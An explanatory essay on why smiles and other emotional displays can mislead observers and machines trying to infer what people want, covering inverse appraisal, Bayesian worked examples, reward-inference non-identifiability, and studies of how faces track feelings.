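# Masked, strategic and culturally regulated emotional displays as misleading evidence of what people value

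## How can a reaction reveal what someone wants?

People often infer what someone wants from their reaction to an event. When Nora unwraps a cookbook on her birthday and smiles, her friend Tom, who chose it, concludes that she wanted one. Psychologists study this skill as part of theory of mind, the capacity to attribute beliefs, desires and feelings to others. Engineers try to reproduce it in reaction-reading systems, software that infers emotions, satisfaction or preferences from people's faces, voices and words. Tom and the software both rely on the assumption that people's reactions reflect how they privately judged the event.

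### From the event to the reader

Several things happen between Nora unwrapping the gift and Tom reaching his conclusion. Nora first makes an appraisal, which means she evaluates the event against her own goals, expectations and standards. The appraisal gives rise to a felt emotion, the emotion she actually has, whatever she shows. The felt emotion affects her display, which is everything others can observe of an emotion in the face, voice, posture or words. Tom, the reader, knows what the gift was and sees her smile, and he must infer her appraisal and felt emotion from these.

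The core idea of appraisal theory is that emotions come from how people evaluate events, not directly from the events. *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* (Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2023) phrases the main appraisals as questions. Did the person get what they wanted? Who caused the event, and with what intention? Could the person influence the situation, and how likely was the outcome?

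One event can produce opposite feelings because people judge it against what they want. *Human-like Affective Cognition in Foundation Models* (Gandhi, Lynch and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Amy, a student who wants to attend a local state college while her parents prefer a private liberal arts college. If only the private college admits her, she is disappointed, though another applicant might celebrate the same letter. A friend who does not know her preference can work out which college she wanted from the outcome and her disappointment. Her emotion also depends on other appraisals. If she believes that her own application caused the rejection, she may feel regret or frustration.

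A reaction can give information about beliefs as well as desires. Bonard argues in *The Belief–Desire Appraisal Theory of Emotion* that appraisals are operations on pairs of beliefs and desires. Nora's pleasure depends on her wanting a cookbook, and her surprise on her not having expected one.

Appraisal theory has solid but far from perfect empirical support. *Associations between cognitive appraisals and emotions* (Yeo and Ong, 2024) pooled 2,634 effect sizes from 309 studies. Three quarters of the links that earlier researchers had hypothesised between particular appraisals and emotions were statistically significant. The average correlation was .33, which means that one appraisal alone accounts for roughly a tenth of the variation in an emotion. So even a reader who knew exactly what Nora felt would still be partly guessing at why.

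### Desires and values

Wanting a cookbook is a desire for one particular outcome, whereas a value is broader and more lasting. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz (2022) describes values as beliefs about desirable goals that apply across specific actions and situations, serve as standards, and are inextricably linked to feeling.

Reactions can be evidence of what people value because values are linked to feelings. The European Social Survey's *ESS core questionnaire human values* (2023) gives the example of independence. People who value it become aroused when it is threatened, despair when they cannot protect it and are happy when they can express it.

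A single reaction is still a poor guide to what someone values, because many values could explain it. Nora may have smiled because she loves cooking, loves feeding guests or treasures Tom's friendship, or only because her old cookbook fell apart last week. To tell which, Tom needs to see how she reacts to events where these explanations predict different reactions. If she is just as pleased with a hand-knitted scarf from him but shrugs at an expensive pan from her employer, friendship is a better explanation than a love of cooking.

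Collecting more reactions corrects accidental errors, such as a smile Tom misread one evening, but not regular ones. If Nora smiles politely at every present, Tom ends up with a long, consistent record, which is what he would expect if her smiles reflected what she values.

### Inverse appraisal

Inverse appraisal is reasoning backwards from a display and an event to the beliefs and desires that would explain the display. Some researchers call it reverse appraisal, following de Melo and colleagues, who studied it in economic games. *Computational Models of Emotion Inference in Theory of Mind* (Ong, Zaki and Goodman, 2018) treats it as one of several inferences that people draw from a single mental model of how emotions work. In this model, an outcome, together with a person's beliefs and desires, causes an emotion, and the emotion causes expressions and actions. The paper gives the example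 of someone who looks surprised and happy on receiving a gift, which leads an observer to infer that the gift was both unexpected and wanted.

They write the inference as an application of Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

P(b, d | x, o) ∝ P(b, d) × Σₑ P(x | e) × P(e | b, d, o)

Here b stands for the person's beliefs, d for desires, o for the outcome, e for the felt emotion and x for the display. The vertical bar means "given", and ∝ means "is proportional to". The reader calculates the right-hand side for every combination of beliefs and desires under consideration, then rescales the results to add up to one.

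- P(b, d | x, o) is the answer the reader is after: how probable each combination of beliefs and desires is, once the reader has seen the display and the outcome.
- P(b, d) is the prior, or how probable that combination seemed before the reaction. If Nora cooks every weekend, Tom's prior that she would like a cookbook is already high.
- P(e | b, d, o) is appraisal run forwards. It is the probability that someone with those beliefs and desires would feel a given emotion at this outcome.
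- P(x | e) is the probability that a person who feels that emotion would show this display. What a reader assumes about these probabilities is the reader's expression model.
- Σₑ is a sum over all the emotions the person might be feeling. The reader needs it because the felt emotion itself is out of sight.

An example with invented numbers shows how the parts work together. Leaving beliefs aside, suppose Tom thinks there is a 50% chance that Nora wanted the cookbook, and he considers only two emotions, delight and disappointment. He puts the chance of delight at 90% if she wanted the book and 20% if she did not. He also thinks that delighted people smile 80% of the time and disappointed people 10% of the time. The chance of a smile is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73 if she wanted the book, and 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.24 if she did not. The priors are equal and cancel out, so after Nora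 smiles, Tom should put the chance that she wanted the book at 0.73 out of 0.97, or about 75%. That figure would be lower if he thought that disappointed people smile more often.

In the formula, the display x depends only on the felt emotion e. But Nora also wants to avoid hurting Tom, and that desire can make her smile without making her like the cookbook any better. Ong and colleagues note that people have goals to regulate their emotions, but leave open how observers reason about such goals and how researchers could fit them into a causal model.

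### Do people reason this way?

At 18 months, but not at 14 months, children can use an adult's positive and negative reactions to work out that the adult likes a food the child does not. *Rational Inference of Beliefs and Desires From Emotional Expressions* (Wu, Baker and colleagues, 2017) tests whether adults follow anything like Bayes' rule when they make such inferences, using a series of experiments about two coworkers, Grace and John.

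In one scenario, Grace learns that a plane has crashed on a route John often flies. She wants him either to live or to die, and she believes either that he was on that plane or that he was on a safe one. In the other, she finds an unlabelled container of white powder at a chemical factory and puts some in John's coffee, believing it to be either sugar or poison. John then lives or dies. The two desires, two beliefs and two outcomes make eight cases, and the researchers chose photographs of facial expressions for each. Grace looked broadly positive if she got what she wanted and negative if she did not, with surprise mixed in if the outcome contradicted her belief.

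The researchers tested the formula with separate groups of people. Some rated how plausible each combination of belief and desire was beforehand, and how plausible each face was for a Grace with a known belief and desire. The researchers multiplied these ratings together, as Bayes' rule requires, and compared the result with the beliefs and desires inferred by people who saw only the scenario, the outcome and the face.

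| Scenario | Grace's reactions on view | What participants recovered | Correlation with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plane crash | To the actual outcome | Belief and desire in two of eight cases; the desire alone in six | .954 |
| Plane crash | To the expected and the actual outcome | Belief and desire in all eight cases | .953 |
| Plane crash, simpler unblended faces | To the expected and the actual outcome | Belief and desire in 11 of 12 cases | .950 |
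| White powder | To the actual outcome | Belief and desire in four of eight cases; the desire alone in four | .985 |
| White powder | To the expected and the actual outcome | Belief and desire in five of eight cases; the desire alone in two | .950 |

Participants inferred desires much more easily than beliefs. From a single face, they could nearly always tell whether Grace had wanted John to live. They made little use of surprise, although people could see it in the faces when asked. Seeing a second face helped a great deal. If Grace looked happy at what she expected and unhappy at what happened, participants concluded that she had been wrong about the facts.

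In one of the powder cases, Grace wants John to live and believes the powder is poison, but puts it in his coffee anyway. She is pleased and surprised when he survives. Participants who saw only that final reaction correctly inferred that she wanted him to live, but wrongly inferred that she thought the powder was sugar. They assumed that people act sensibly to get what they want. Wu and colleagues point out that this assumption fails in cases of coercion, addiction or compulsion.

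The model made the same mistakes as participants, so the correlations are high even where participants got Grace's beliefs wrong. Without the facial reactions in the model, the correlations fell to between .09 and .53, so participants were using the faces. The fit was a little lower, at .908, when film clips of a professional actor replaced the photographs in the first powder experiment.

Other tests of the Bayesian approach have produced less clear-cut results. *Face and context integration in emotion inference is limited and variable* found that people combine a face with its situation only to a limited extent when judging an emotion, and that the extent varies between emotions and individuals.

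A high correlation here also measures only how closely the model matches observers, and observers can all be wrong in the same way. Houlihan and colleagues make this point about their own related model, saying that they aim to describe people's intuitive theory of emotion and do not test whether it is accurate.

In the Grace experiments, the researchers composed the face from a chosen state of mind and counted that state as the "correct" answer, so Grace could not have been hiding anything. Ong and colleagues observe that Wu and colleagues assumed perfect emotion recognition. Wu and colleagues' model treated the emotion as correctly read from the face, with no separate step in which a person might feel one thing and show another. Wu and colleagues leave masking, the pressure to conceal emotions and cultural differences to future research.

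Tests of AI systems have had the same gap. Gandhi and colleagues generated 1,280 short scenarios like Amy's and gave them to 567 people and three language models, GPT-4, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5. In one set, people used the outcome, the character's emotion and the character's sense of control to infer whether the outcome matched the character's goal. They agreed with the majority answer 86% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models, now several generations old, tended to agree with human intuitions about as well as people agreed with one another, and sometimes better. But when the task was to infer what the character wanted, the text stated the character's emotion, and any face the researchers added matched the emotion they had assigned, so neither the people nor the models had to judge whether the emotion was sincere.

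### The link between feeling and display

That question is entirely about P(x | e), the probability of a display given a felt emotion. Tom may know Nora's tastes well and understand perfectly how disappointment arises, and still misjudge whether she likes her present because he is wrong about this probability.

Nora's reaction can be shaped by things that have little to do with the cookbook. She may have grown up with the rule that a guest of honour never looks disappointed. This is a display rule, a learned social norm about which emotions to show, to whom and how strongly. She may use expressive suppression, deliberately holding back the outward signs of an emotion while she feels it, so that Tom sees a calm face when she is dismayed. Or she may mask her dismay by displaying another emotion, typically with a smile.

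People also put on expressions to influence whoever is watching. A buyer who is delighted with a price may frown at it, hoping for a lower one. Some people's faces move very little when they are happy, or move in ways a stranger does not recognise as happiness, even though they are hiding nothing.

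## What goes wrong when the reader assumes an open face?

An open face shows what its owner feels, in the same way whoever is watching. A reader who assumes an open face uses one expression model, P(x | e), for everybody and every occasion. A more realistic model puts more behind the vertical bar:

P(x | e, a, c, m, k)

Here a is the audience, c is the person's culture, m is any motive for showing or hiding a feeling, and k is the kind of person, such as someone whose face moves a lot or hardly at all.

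*Cognition-Oriented Emotion Tracing from Causes to Consequences in Real-World Social Scenes* (2026) gives the example of a student who is sad but forces a smile because a rival is present. A reader who uses P(x | e) will probably conclude that she is happy. A reader who also considers the rival will find it much less surprising that a sad person would smile.

Readers can often see the audience and may know the culture, but they usually cannot see the person's motive or what kind of person they are. They therefore have to average over the possibilities, just as the basic formula averages over the emotions the person might be feeling.

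### A reserved diner and a polite one

Priya runs a small restaurant and wants to know whether Leon, a regular, likes her new stew. She starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that he does. She assumes that diners smile 80% of the time at a dish they like and 10% at one they dislike. Leon is reserved, and he actually smiles 30% of the time at a dish he likes and 20% at one he dislikes.

Leon eats the stew without smiling. Priya assumes he would have a 0.2 probability of not smiling if he liked it and 0.9 if he did not, so she puts the chance that he likes it at 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.9), or 18%. The true probabilities are 0.7 and 0.8, which give 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.8), or 47%. Priya has therefore treated Leon's blank face as strong evidence that he dislikes the stew, when it is hardly evidence at all.

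She then makes the stew the set menu on four more evenings, and Leon never smiles. If his reactions are independent given his taste and habits, the ratios multiply. Priya's odds that he likes the stew fall to (0.2 / 0.9)⁵, a probability of about 0.05%. The correct odds are (0.7 / 0.8)⁵, a probability of about 34%.

Ada, at the next table, smiles 90% of the time at anything a cook puts in front of her, whether or not she likes it. Her smile should therefore leave Priya 50% sure that Ada likes the stew. But Priya assumes that Ada smiles at 80% of the food she likes and 10% of the food she doesn't, so she goes to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1), or 89%. After five smiles she is 99.997% sure.

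### Why more reactions make it worse

Priya would eventually get the right answer even if she sometimes made mistakes about who was smiling. Suppose her diners smiled at the rates she assumes, but one time in ten she mistook a smile for no smile, or the reverse. Diners who liked the stew would then seem to smile 74% of the time, and those who disliked it 18%. The break-even point of her model is about 42%. She grows more certain that someone likes the dish if they seem to smile more often than that, and more certain that they don't if they seem to smile less often. Both rates fall on the correct side of the break-even point.

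Leon's reserve causes a systematic error. He smiles at only 30% of the food he likes, which is below the break-even point, so each extra evening takes Priya further from the truth on average. Ada is always above it. Small differences between people near the break-even point can reverse Priya's conclusion. If two diners both like the stew, the one who smiles 43% of the time will eventually convince her, but the one who smiles 41% of the time never will.

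Engineers meet the same problem in inverse reinforcement learning, where a machine watches someone's behaviour and infers the reward they are pursuing. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong and Bhatia, 2022) constructs small biases in behaviour that produce arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. Under assumptions that Hong and Bhatia consider reasonable, however, the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of the person, so improving that model reliably helps.

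Priya would do better to ignore Leon's reactions. Log loss, a common score for probability judgements, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the truth, so lower is better. If Priya stays at 50%, her log loss is 0.693. If she reads one of Leon's reactions with the wrong expression model, it averages 0.914. With the right model it averages 0.686, which is barely better than staying at 50% because his face carries so little information.

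Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with systematic biases such as optimism and short-sightedness, because nobody knows a real person's true reward well enough to check a learner's inferences against it. When the learner treated a biased person as rational apart from random mistakes, its inferences could be worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior. A learner that assumed the right type of bias did better than one that assumed random mistakes, even when its estimate of the bias's strength was only roughly right.

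They also found that a biased person can be easier to read than a rational one, if the learner has the right model of the bias. In one of their driving examples, a rational driver behaves the same way whether or not he cares about speed, but a short-sighted driver who cares about speed starts to overtake, which reveals his preference. The same can be true of faces. Suppose a diner goes quiet over food he likes and smiles to cover disappointment, so that he smiles 10% of the time when he likes a dish and 80% of the time when he doesn't. After one unsmiling reaction, someone who knows his habits should be 82% confident that he likes the dish, while Priya would be only 18% confident.

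### Allowing for different kinds of people

Priya can improve her estimate without knowing that Leon is reserved. She can treat him as equally likely to be an expressive diner, with her original rates, or a reserved one, with Leon's actual rates, and use his reactions to judge both his taste and his type. The probability of an unsmiling face is then 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.45 if he likes the stew and 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.85 if he does not, so if he doesn't smile, the probability that he likes it is 35%.

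Leon does not change type between meals, so to combine several evenings she has to calculate the probability of the whole run of reactions for each type before averaging over the types. Five unsmiling reactions have a probability of 0.5 × 0.2⁵ + 0.5 × 0.7⁵ = 0.084 if he likes the stew and 0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.8⁵ = 0.459 if he does not, so the probability that he likes it is about 15%.

| Leon's reactions | Chance he likes the stew, assuming an open face | Even odds on "expressive" and "reserved" | Using his true rates |
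|---|---|---|---|
| 1, unsmiling | 18% | 35% | 47% |
| 5, all unsmiling | 0.05% | 15% | 34% |
| 10, with 3 smiles | 1.4% | 51% | 57% |
| 100, with 30 smiles | practically 0% | 94% | 94% |

In the last two rows, Leon likes the stew and smiles at his usual rate. After ten reactions, the cautious Priya is 89% sure that he is reserved, and from then on she reads his few smiles almost as well as someone who has known him for years. If she assumes an open face instead, a hundred of these reactions make her practically certain that he doesn't like the stew.

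If Leon is expressive, caution leaves Priya's estimate at 15% after five blank faces, when it should be 0.05%. How much caution makes sense depends on how common reserved people are. If Priya thinks that only one diner in ten is reserved, five blank faces bring her estimate down to 3%.

Priya's list of types also has to include Ada's actual type. If the list has only "expressive" and "reserved", five smiles from Ada still make Priya 99.9% confident. If she adds a third type who smiles 90% of the time at everything, and starts by treating all three as equally likely, she is 62.5% confident after one smile and 61% confident after five. The extra smiles don't help because they mostly show that Ada is someone who smiles at everything.

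People seem able to learn to read emotion differently in different faces. Plate, Wood and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistic Learning of Emotion Categories*, showed children and adults faces ranging from neutral to angry. Participants quickly shifted the point at which they called a face angry, depending on the range of faces they had seen. When they saw several actors, they learned a separate boundary for each.

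### When taste and habits are both unknown

Priya could learn Leon's type because each combination of taste and type on her list had its own smile rate (80%, 10%, 30% or 20%). Suppose instead that she has no idea how often people of either taste smile. If a new customer smiles at the stew 80% of the time, he may like it and show it, or dislike it and mask that 80% of the time. Any given sequence of smiles is equally likely under either explanation, so her odds don't change, however many evenings she watches. Statisticians say that his taste is not identifiable from his displays.

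This does no harm if Priya only wants to predict his face, since both explanations predict a smile tomorrow. But they make different predictions about whether he would order the stew if nobody were watching, which is what she needs to know to plan a menu. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a similar distinction for models of people's choices. Several sets of preferences and beliefs can fit the same choices, but some "what if" predictions are the same under all of them.

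In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a general version of this for behaviour. They describe a person as a reward function, which represents how much the person values each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns those values into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour and wants to recover both the reward function and the planner.

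Their theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward. The one-line proof is to choose the planner that always produces the observed behaviour, whatever the reward. Priya's equivalent is a customer who smiles at everything, whatever they think of the stew. Even someone who knew exactly what a person would do in every situation could not rule out any set of wants. Whatever an agent did to serve such a person, under some possible reward function it would lose at least half as much value as the worst possible course of action could lose.

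The obvious reply is that most of these explanations are silly, and a sensible observer prefers simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann test this by measuring the simplicity of an explanation as the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They give three silly explanations that are about as short as any can be:

- The person wants nothing and just behaves this way.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do, and does it.
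- The person wants to avoid everything they do, and is perfectly perverse about getting what they want.

The third is a special case of a more troublesome trick. Any sensible explanation can be altered by reversing everything the person wants and reversing the planner so that it pursues the opposite of what it is given. The predicted behaviour stays the same, and the program needs only a few more symbols. We therefore can't use simplicity to distinguish someone who wants a thing and pursues it from someone who wants the opposite and always gets it wrong. For faces, the two explanations would be that a diner smiles at what he likes or that he smiles at what he dislikes.

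Their claim that the sensible explanation is much longer than the silly ones is weaker than their proofs. They offer it as a conjecture, based on how intricate human bias is. For example, irrelevant numbers seem to sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. But human behaviour is intricate too, so the shortest program that produces it might well compute it from the person's real wants and biases, which would make the silly explanations slightly longer. The argument might also count against relying on simplicity in physics, where it works well, because physicists could rewrite their laws and starting conditions in equally silly ways. A defender can answer that physicists only have to predict what happens, which they can check by experiment, whereas even perfect predictions of behaviour would not show that it had been divided correctly into wants and mistakes.

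The objection weakens the claim that simplicity favours silly explanations. It is less effective against the reversal trick, because the mirror image of the shortest explanation is almost as short. Which of the two is shorter may depend on the programming language, so a difference of a few symbols is a poor basis for deciding what someone wants.

People judge what others want all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions they did not get from observation alone, and call these normative assumptions. One such assumption about faces might be that people do not usually fake pleasure when they are alone.

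*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested two such assumptions on simulated agents moving around a grid. The first was that the agent is fairly good at getting what it wants, which rules out the perverse explanations. The second was that the observer knows what the agent wants in some tasks, and can learn its biases there before applying them to other tasks. Both also required the agent to plan in the same way across similar tasks. Learning the biases could beat assuming the wrong ones, but the neural network that learned them was inaccurate enough to lose more than it gained.

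### What breaks the tie

Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a poker hand in which Alice has very strong cards and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she is probably winning. Or she may want to seduce him by letting him win, and have guessed from his confidence that his hand is even better. Her call fits both explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann note that in practice one could tell which is true by watching her in other situations, such as when she knows Bob's cards, but that doing so already relies on a great many normative assumptions.

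Private reactions are the nearest equivalent for faces. If Ada grimaces at her stew when Priya goes back to the kitchen, her earlier smile was probably for Priya's benefit. Wu and Schulz (2017) tested this kind of inference in *What do you really think?*. A basketball fan looks happy in front of a player he knows and sad behind the player's back, or the other way round, and nobody says which team either of them supports. The private face shows which side the fan wanted to win. The public face is still evidence, but of which side the player is on, because the fan adjusted it to suit him. In a larger study of 211 children, *Understanding Social Display Rules*, Wu and Schulz (2019) found that even seven-year-olds could work out both.

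To use public and private reactions together, a reader has to assume that the person's taste is the same in both settings and only the way they express it differs. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) makes a similar assumption about demonstrations given to a robot. The researchers collect some demonstrations without guidance and others after pointing out features the person may have overlooked. They model how closely the person was attending separately for each batch, but assume the same preferences for both.

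Choices are also evidence of what people like. Suppose Priya takes the stew off the set menu and offers it alongside other dishes, and people order it half the time if they like it and 10% of the time if they do not. After seeing Ada's smiles, a well-informed Priya was still only 50% confident that Ada liked the stew, but an order from Ada would raise that to 83%. *The Child as Econometrician* uses a single Bayesian model for both choices and emotional responses, and its predictions are consistent with children's judgements about what other people like from either kind of evidence.

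But choices can mislead too. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys a product in flashy packaging because he had no real chance to judge the cheaper one on its merits. A robot that does not account for this will wrongly infer that he values flashy packaging. In the worst case, a mistake about the available options pushes the learner towards the opposite of the true reward, though some mistakes do much less harm. Ada may order the stew because it is the only dish she can afford. Her budget would not make her smile at it, though, and wanting to please Priya would not make it cheaper. Combining a choice with a reaction helps most when different things distort them.

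Asking Ada is not much better by that standard. She will tell Priya that the stew is delicious for the same reason she smiles at it. What she tells a friend who is about to order is better evidence, because a polite lie would spoil the friend's dinner. In either case, Priya has to assume something about when people tell the truth, and she cannot learn that from the words alone.

The most direct evidence about an expression model comes from events where the reader already knows what the person wanted. If Leon's sister tells Priya which ten dishes he loves and which ten he cannot stand, and he smiles at three of the first and two of the second, Priya can estimate how often he smiles at food he loves and at food he hates. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to machines, training a model on examples of behaviour paired with known rewards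 so that it can predict rewards directly from behaviour, without any theory of how people act. The model scored close to the maximum on a benchmark built around clumsy or biased behaviour. However, the method depends on new behaviour coming from the same distribution as the training examples, and Leon's smiling habits may change when he brings his mother to dinner.

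## How closely do faces follow feelings when nobody is hiding anything?

The smile rates for Leon and Ada are invented, but psychologists have measured real ones in much the way Priya could use the list from Leon's sister. They show people something that should provoke a particular emotion, such as a funny film or a disgusting photograph, ask what they felt, and count how often the expected face appears. Most participants have little reason to pretend, so the resulting rate is an estimate of P(x | e) for people who are not trying to hide anything.

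The list of expected faces goes back to Charles Darwin, and the American psychologist Paul Ekman made it famous. It pairs happiness with a smile, sadness with a frown, anger with a scowl, disgust with a wrinkled nose, fear with a wide-eyed gasp, and surprise with raised eyebrows and a dropped jaw. Many researchers score faces with the Facial Action Coding System, a catalogue of visible movements such as "inner brow raiser" and "lip corner puller". Coders note which movements occur in a video, without deciding what the person feels.

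### How often the expected face appears

*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviews the evidence for the common belief that faces reveal emotions. It relies partly on a 2017 meta-analysis by Juan Durán, Rainer Reisenzein and José-Miguel Fernández-Dols of 37 articles on how people moved their faces during emotional events. For every emotion except fear, people made the expected face more often than chance would predict, but most of the time they did something else. The average effect sizes for the six emotions, a mix of correlations and proportions, ranged from .09 to .41, and a few were based on only one or two results.

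An expanded version in 2018 covered 76 studies and 4,487 people. On average, the expected face appeared in 22% of emotional episodes, ranging from 11% to 35% for individual emotions. The correlation between the strength of the emotion and the intensity of the expression averaged .31 and ranged from .06 to .45.

How closely faces follow feelings depends heavily on how strictly researchers define the expected expression. In *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021) found that the full expression accompanied the emotion at an average rate of .13, which rose to .23 when they also counted partial expressions. The intensity of the emotion and the intensity of the expression had a correlation of .30. The link was strongest for disgust and weakest for surprise.

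Barrett and colleagues call these rates "reliability" and follow earlier psychologists in treating 70% or more as strong evidence, 40% to 69% as moderate and 20% to 39% as weak. But someone reading a face also needs to know the expression's specificity, or how rarely it appears when the person does not feel that emotion. Most studies do not report this.

Suppose Tom thinks there is a 50% chance that Nora is delighted, and that delighted people make the expected face 22% of the time. If people who aren't delighted make it 5% of the time, seeing it should raise his estimate to 81%. If they make it 15% of the time, his estimate should rise to only 59%. Not seeing the face should change his estimate very little in either case. Even if only delighted people made the face, its absence should lower his estimate no further than 44%.

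### Is the link stronger than it looks?

Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023), in *Emotions Do Reliably Co-Occur With Predicted Facial Signals*, replied that the association in the 2021 numbers is substantial. They estimate that it is up to 50% larger than a typical finding in social psychology, and larger than about three quarters of the effects reported in earlier meta-analyses in personality and social psychology.

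The two sides are partly answering different questions. A correlation of .30 is good evidence that feelings influence faces, but it also means that the strength of the emotion accounts for about 9% of the variation in the expression, so a single face is a poor basis for judging what one person feels.

Witkower and colleagues also object that Durán and Fernández-Dols left out studies that follow the same person through several emotions. This is a serious objection. Leon might rarely smile but still smile more at food he likes, and comparing him with other diners could miss that.

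Faces may also follow feelings more closely than studies suggest, because feelings are hard to measure. Researchers have no objective test for an emotion. In anger, for example, the skin's electrical conductance can rise, fall or stay the same. Researchers therefore usually have to ask people what they felt, and any errors in the answers will tend to weaken the measured link.

Reisenzein and colleagues (2013) reviewed laboratory experiments and found a close link between amusement and smiling, but a low to moderate one between smiling and other positive emotions. Surprised or disgusted people made even part of the traditional face for that emotion only in a minority of cases. They concluded that neither weak emotions nor participants holding back seemed able to account for the gap between feeling and expression.

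Babies are another test, because they cannot deliberately mask what they feel. If concealment were the main reason that adults' faces do not match their emotions, babies' faces should match well. Barrett and colleagues found that the evidence from infants and toddlers did not support a reliable match, though it is hard to establish what a baby feels. In a 1983 experiment, researchers gave babies a cookie and then took it away, and the babies scowled. Joseph Campos, one of those researchers, and his team later concluded that such movements showed general distress and were not reliable signs of anger.

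People make the expected faces much more readily when they pose. In one study, students in China, India, Japan, Korea and the United States heard short scenarios, such as being insulted, and posed the face they thought they would make. In this study and a similar one in Canada and Gabon, the poses matched the expected faces moderately to strongly for anger, fear and surprise. Barrett and colleagues point out that posing measures what people believe about expressions, and those beliefs may come from the same stereotypes that researchers are testing.

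*Faking It Isn't Making It* argues that posed faces cannot test whether people read emotions accurately, because there is no felt emotion to compare with their answers. This problem affects a lot of other research, including the experiments about Grace, in which participants judged photographs chosen to fit her state of mind.

### What thousands of webcam recordings add

In the largest recent study, *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024) collected 45,231 recordings that people made of themselves at home while watching short videos of subjects including births, funerals, practical jokes and landscapes. Participants chose from 34 emotions to describe their reactions. Human raters and a neural network then described the faces, and the researchers tested how well those descriptions predicted the reported feelings.

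One viewer's face only weakly predicted how people in the same country felt on average about a video, with a correlation of .26 in the United States and .14 in Japan. With enough viewers, the average facial expression predicted the average feeling much better, at .70 and .80. A film studio could therefore learn a good deal from the faces of a whole audience but little from one viewer's face.

Some of the variation between faces reflects differences in feeling. People find different things funny, and a viewer's face predicted that viewer's reported feelings better than other people's faces did. Of the variation in reported feelings that faces could explain, about 70% was specific to the individual. Cowen and colleagues could not say how accurately a face reveals one person's feelings, because they did not know how reliable each person's report was.

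Researchers identified 21 kinds of feeling in people's own reports but could distinguish only 12 from faces. Joy and relief looked alike, as did sadness and anger. This matters for inverse appraisal because joy suggests that someone got what they wanted, while relief suggests that they escaped something they feared.

The recordings probably show faces at their most informative, because many participants were trying to make their feelings readable. In a pilot, some participants said they had suppressed their reactions, so the researchers added an instruction to use their faces expressively and let others understand their feelings.

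Cowen, then at Hume AI, which builds emotion-reading software, had earlier worked on a study of expressions in videos from 12 world regions. According to the passage that MindBlog (2020) quotes, 16 patterns of expression went with particular occasions, such as weddings, fireworks and sporting competitions, and 70% of the variation in these associations was common to all the regions. This is evidence that people make certain faces on certain kinds of occasion. But the study linked faces to occasions, not to feelings, and a guest who smiles at a wedding may be happy, polite or both.

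### Who is watching

In a 1979 observational study, Robert Kraut and Robert Johnston found that bowlers often smiled when they turned to their friends but seldom while facing the pins, even after a good roll. Fernández-Dols and María-Angeles Ruiz-Belda found something similar among gold medallists at the 1992 Olympics. During the award ceremony, the medallists smiled mainly when interacting with officials and the public, although they had reason to be happy throughout.

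In two later studies, researchers asked judo winners how happy they were and looked for Duchenne smiles, which also tighten the muscle around the eyes and are often taken as signs of real enjoyment. Only 8 of 55 winners smiled this way in the first study, and 25 of 119 in the second. Whether a fighter was interacting with an audience predicted these smiles better than how happy he said he was.

In 1991 the psychologist Alan Fridlund tested how company affects smiling. People watched a funny film with a friend, alone while believing a friend was watching it in another room, alone while believing the friend was busy with something else, or simply alone. Electrodes on their faces recorded their smiles. Those who believed a friend was watching elsewhere smiled about as much as those with a friend beside them, and more than those who were simply alone. Reported happiness did not explain the differences.

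Ursula Hess and colleagues pointed out that Fridlund had not varied how funny the film was, so amusement may have varied too little for any correlation with smiling to appear. When they used films that differed in funniness, both the film and the company helped to predict how much people smiled.

In *Felt emotion and social context determine the intensity of smiles*, Gratch, Cheng and colleagues (2013) tested the same idea in a game that people wanted to win. At the University of Southern California, 136 people played in pairs, each with a friend or a stranger they could see on live video. They took turns spinning a roulette wheel that the researchers had secretly rigged to control who was ahead and who won. Players rated their joy at several points, and software scored their smiles from 0 to 100 in the two seconds after a spin.

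| State of the game | Average smile, playing a friend | Average smile, playing a stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Just won | 66 | 33 |
| Ahead | 43 | 16 |
| Even | 41 | 20 |
| Behind | 30 | 29 |
| Just lost | 36 | 23 |

Friends and strangers reported nearly the same joy, and both groups enjoyed winning more than losing. Friends' smiles varied with the result of the game, but strangers' smiles showed no reliable relation to it. Friends who had just lost smiled about as much as strangers who had just won. Someone who interpreted both groups' smiles in the same way would think that many winning strangers did not care about the result.

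Nobody in the game had an obvious reason to mislead anyone. Gratch and colleagues suggest that strangers may have held back their smiles to avoid seeming too familiar, or that friends may have chosen to show more. The researchers asked about joy but not about social emotions such as pride, so friends and strangers may also have differed in feelings the researchers didn't measure.

### Is there a true face underneath?

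Ekman's basic emotion theory holds that emotions themselves produce certain expressions, which other influences then modify. Its supporters can attribute a missing smile to display rules, deliberate control, differences in facial muscles, chance or measurement error. Ekman and Wallace Friesen illustrated display rules with a study of Japanese and American film viewers.

Supporters have also loosened the theory. In the online *Debate*, Keltner and Cordaro accept that some emotions have no distinct facial expression, and they include the voice, gaze, posture and touch among the signals of emotion. Someone who looks only at the face may therefore miss an emotion that is clear from the voice.

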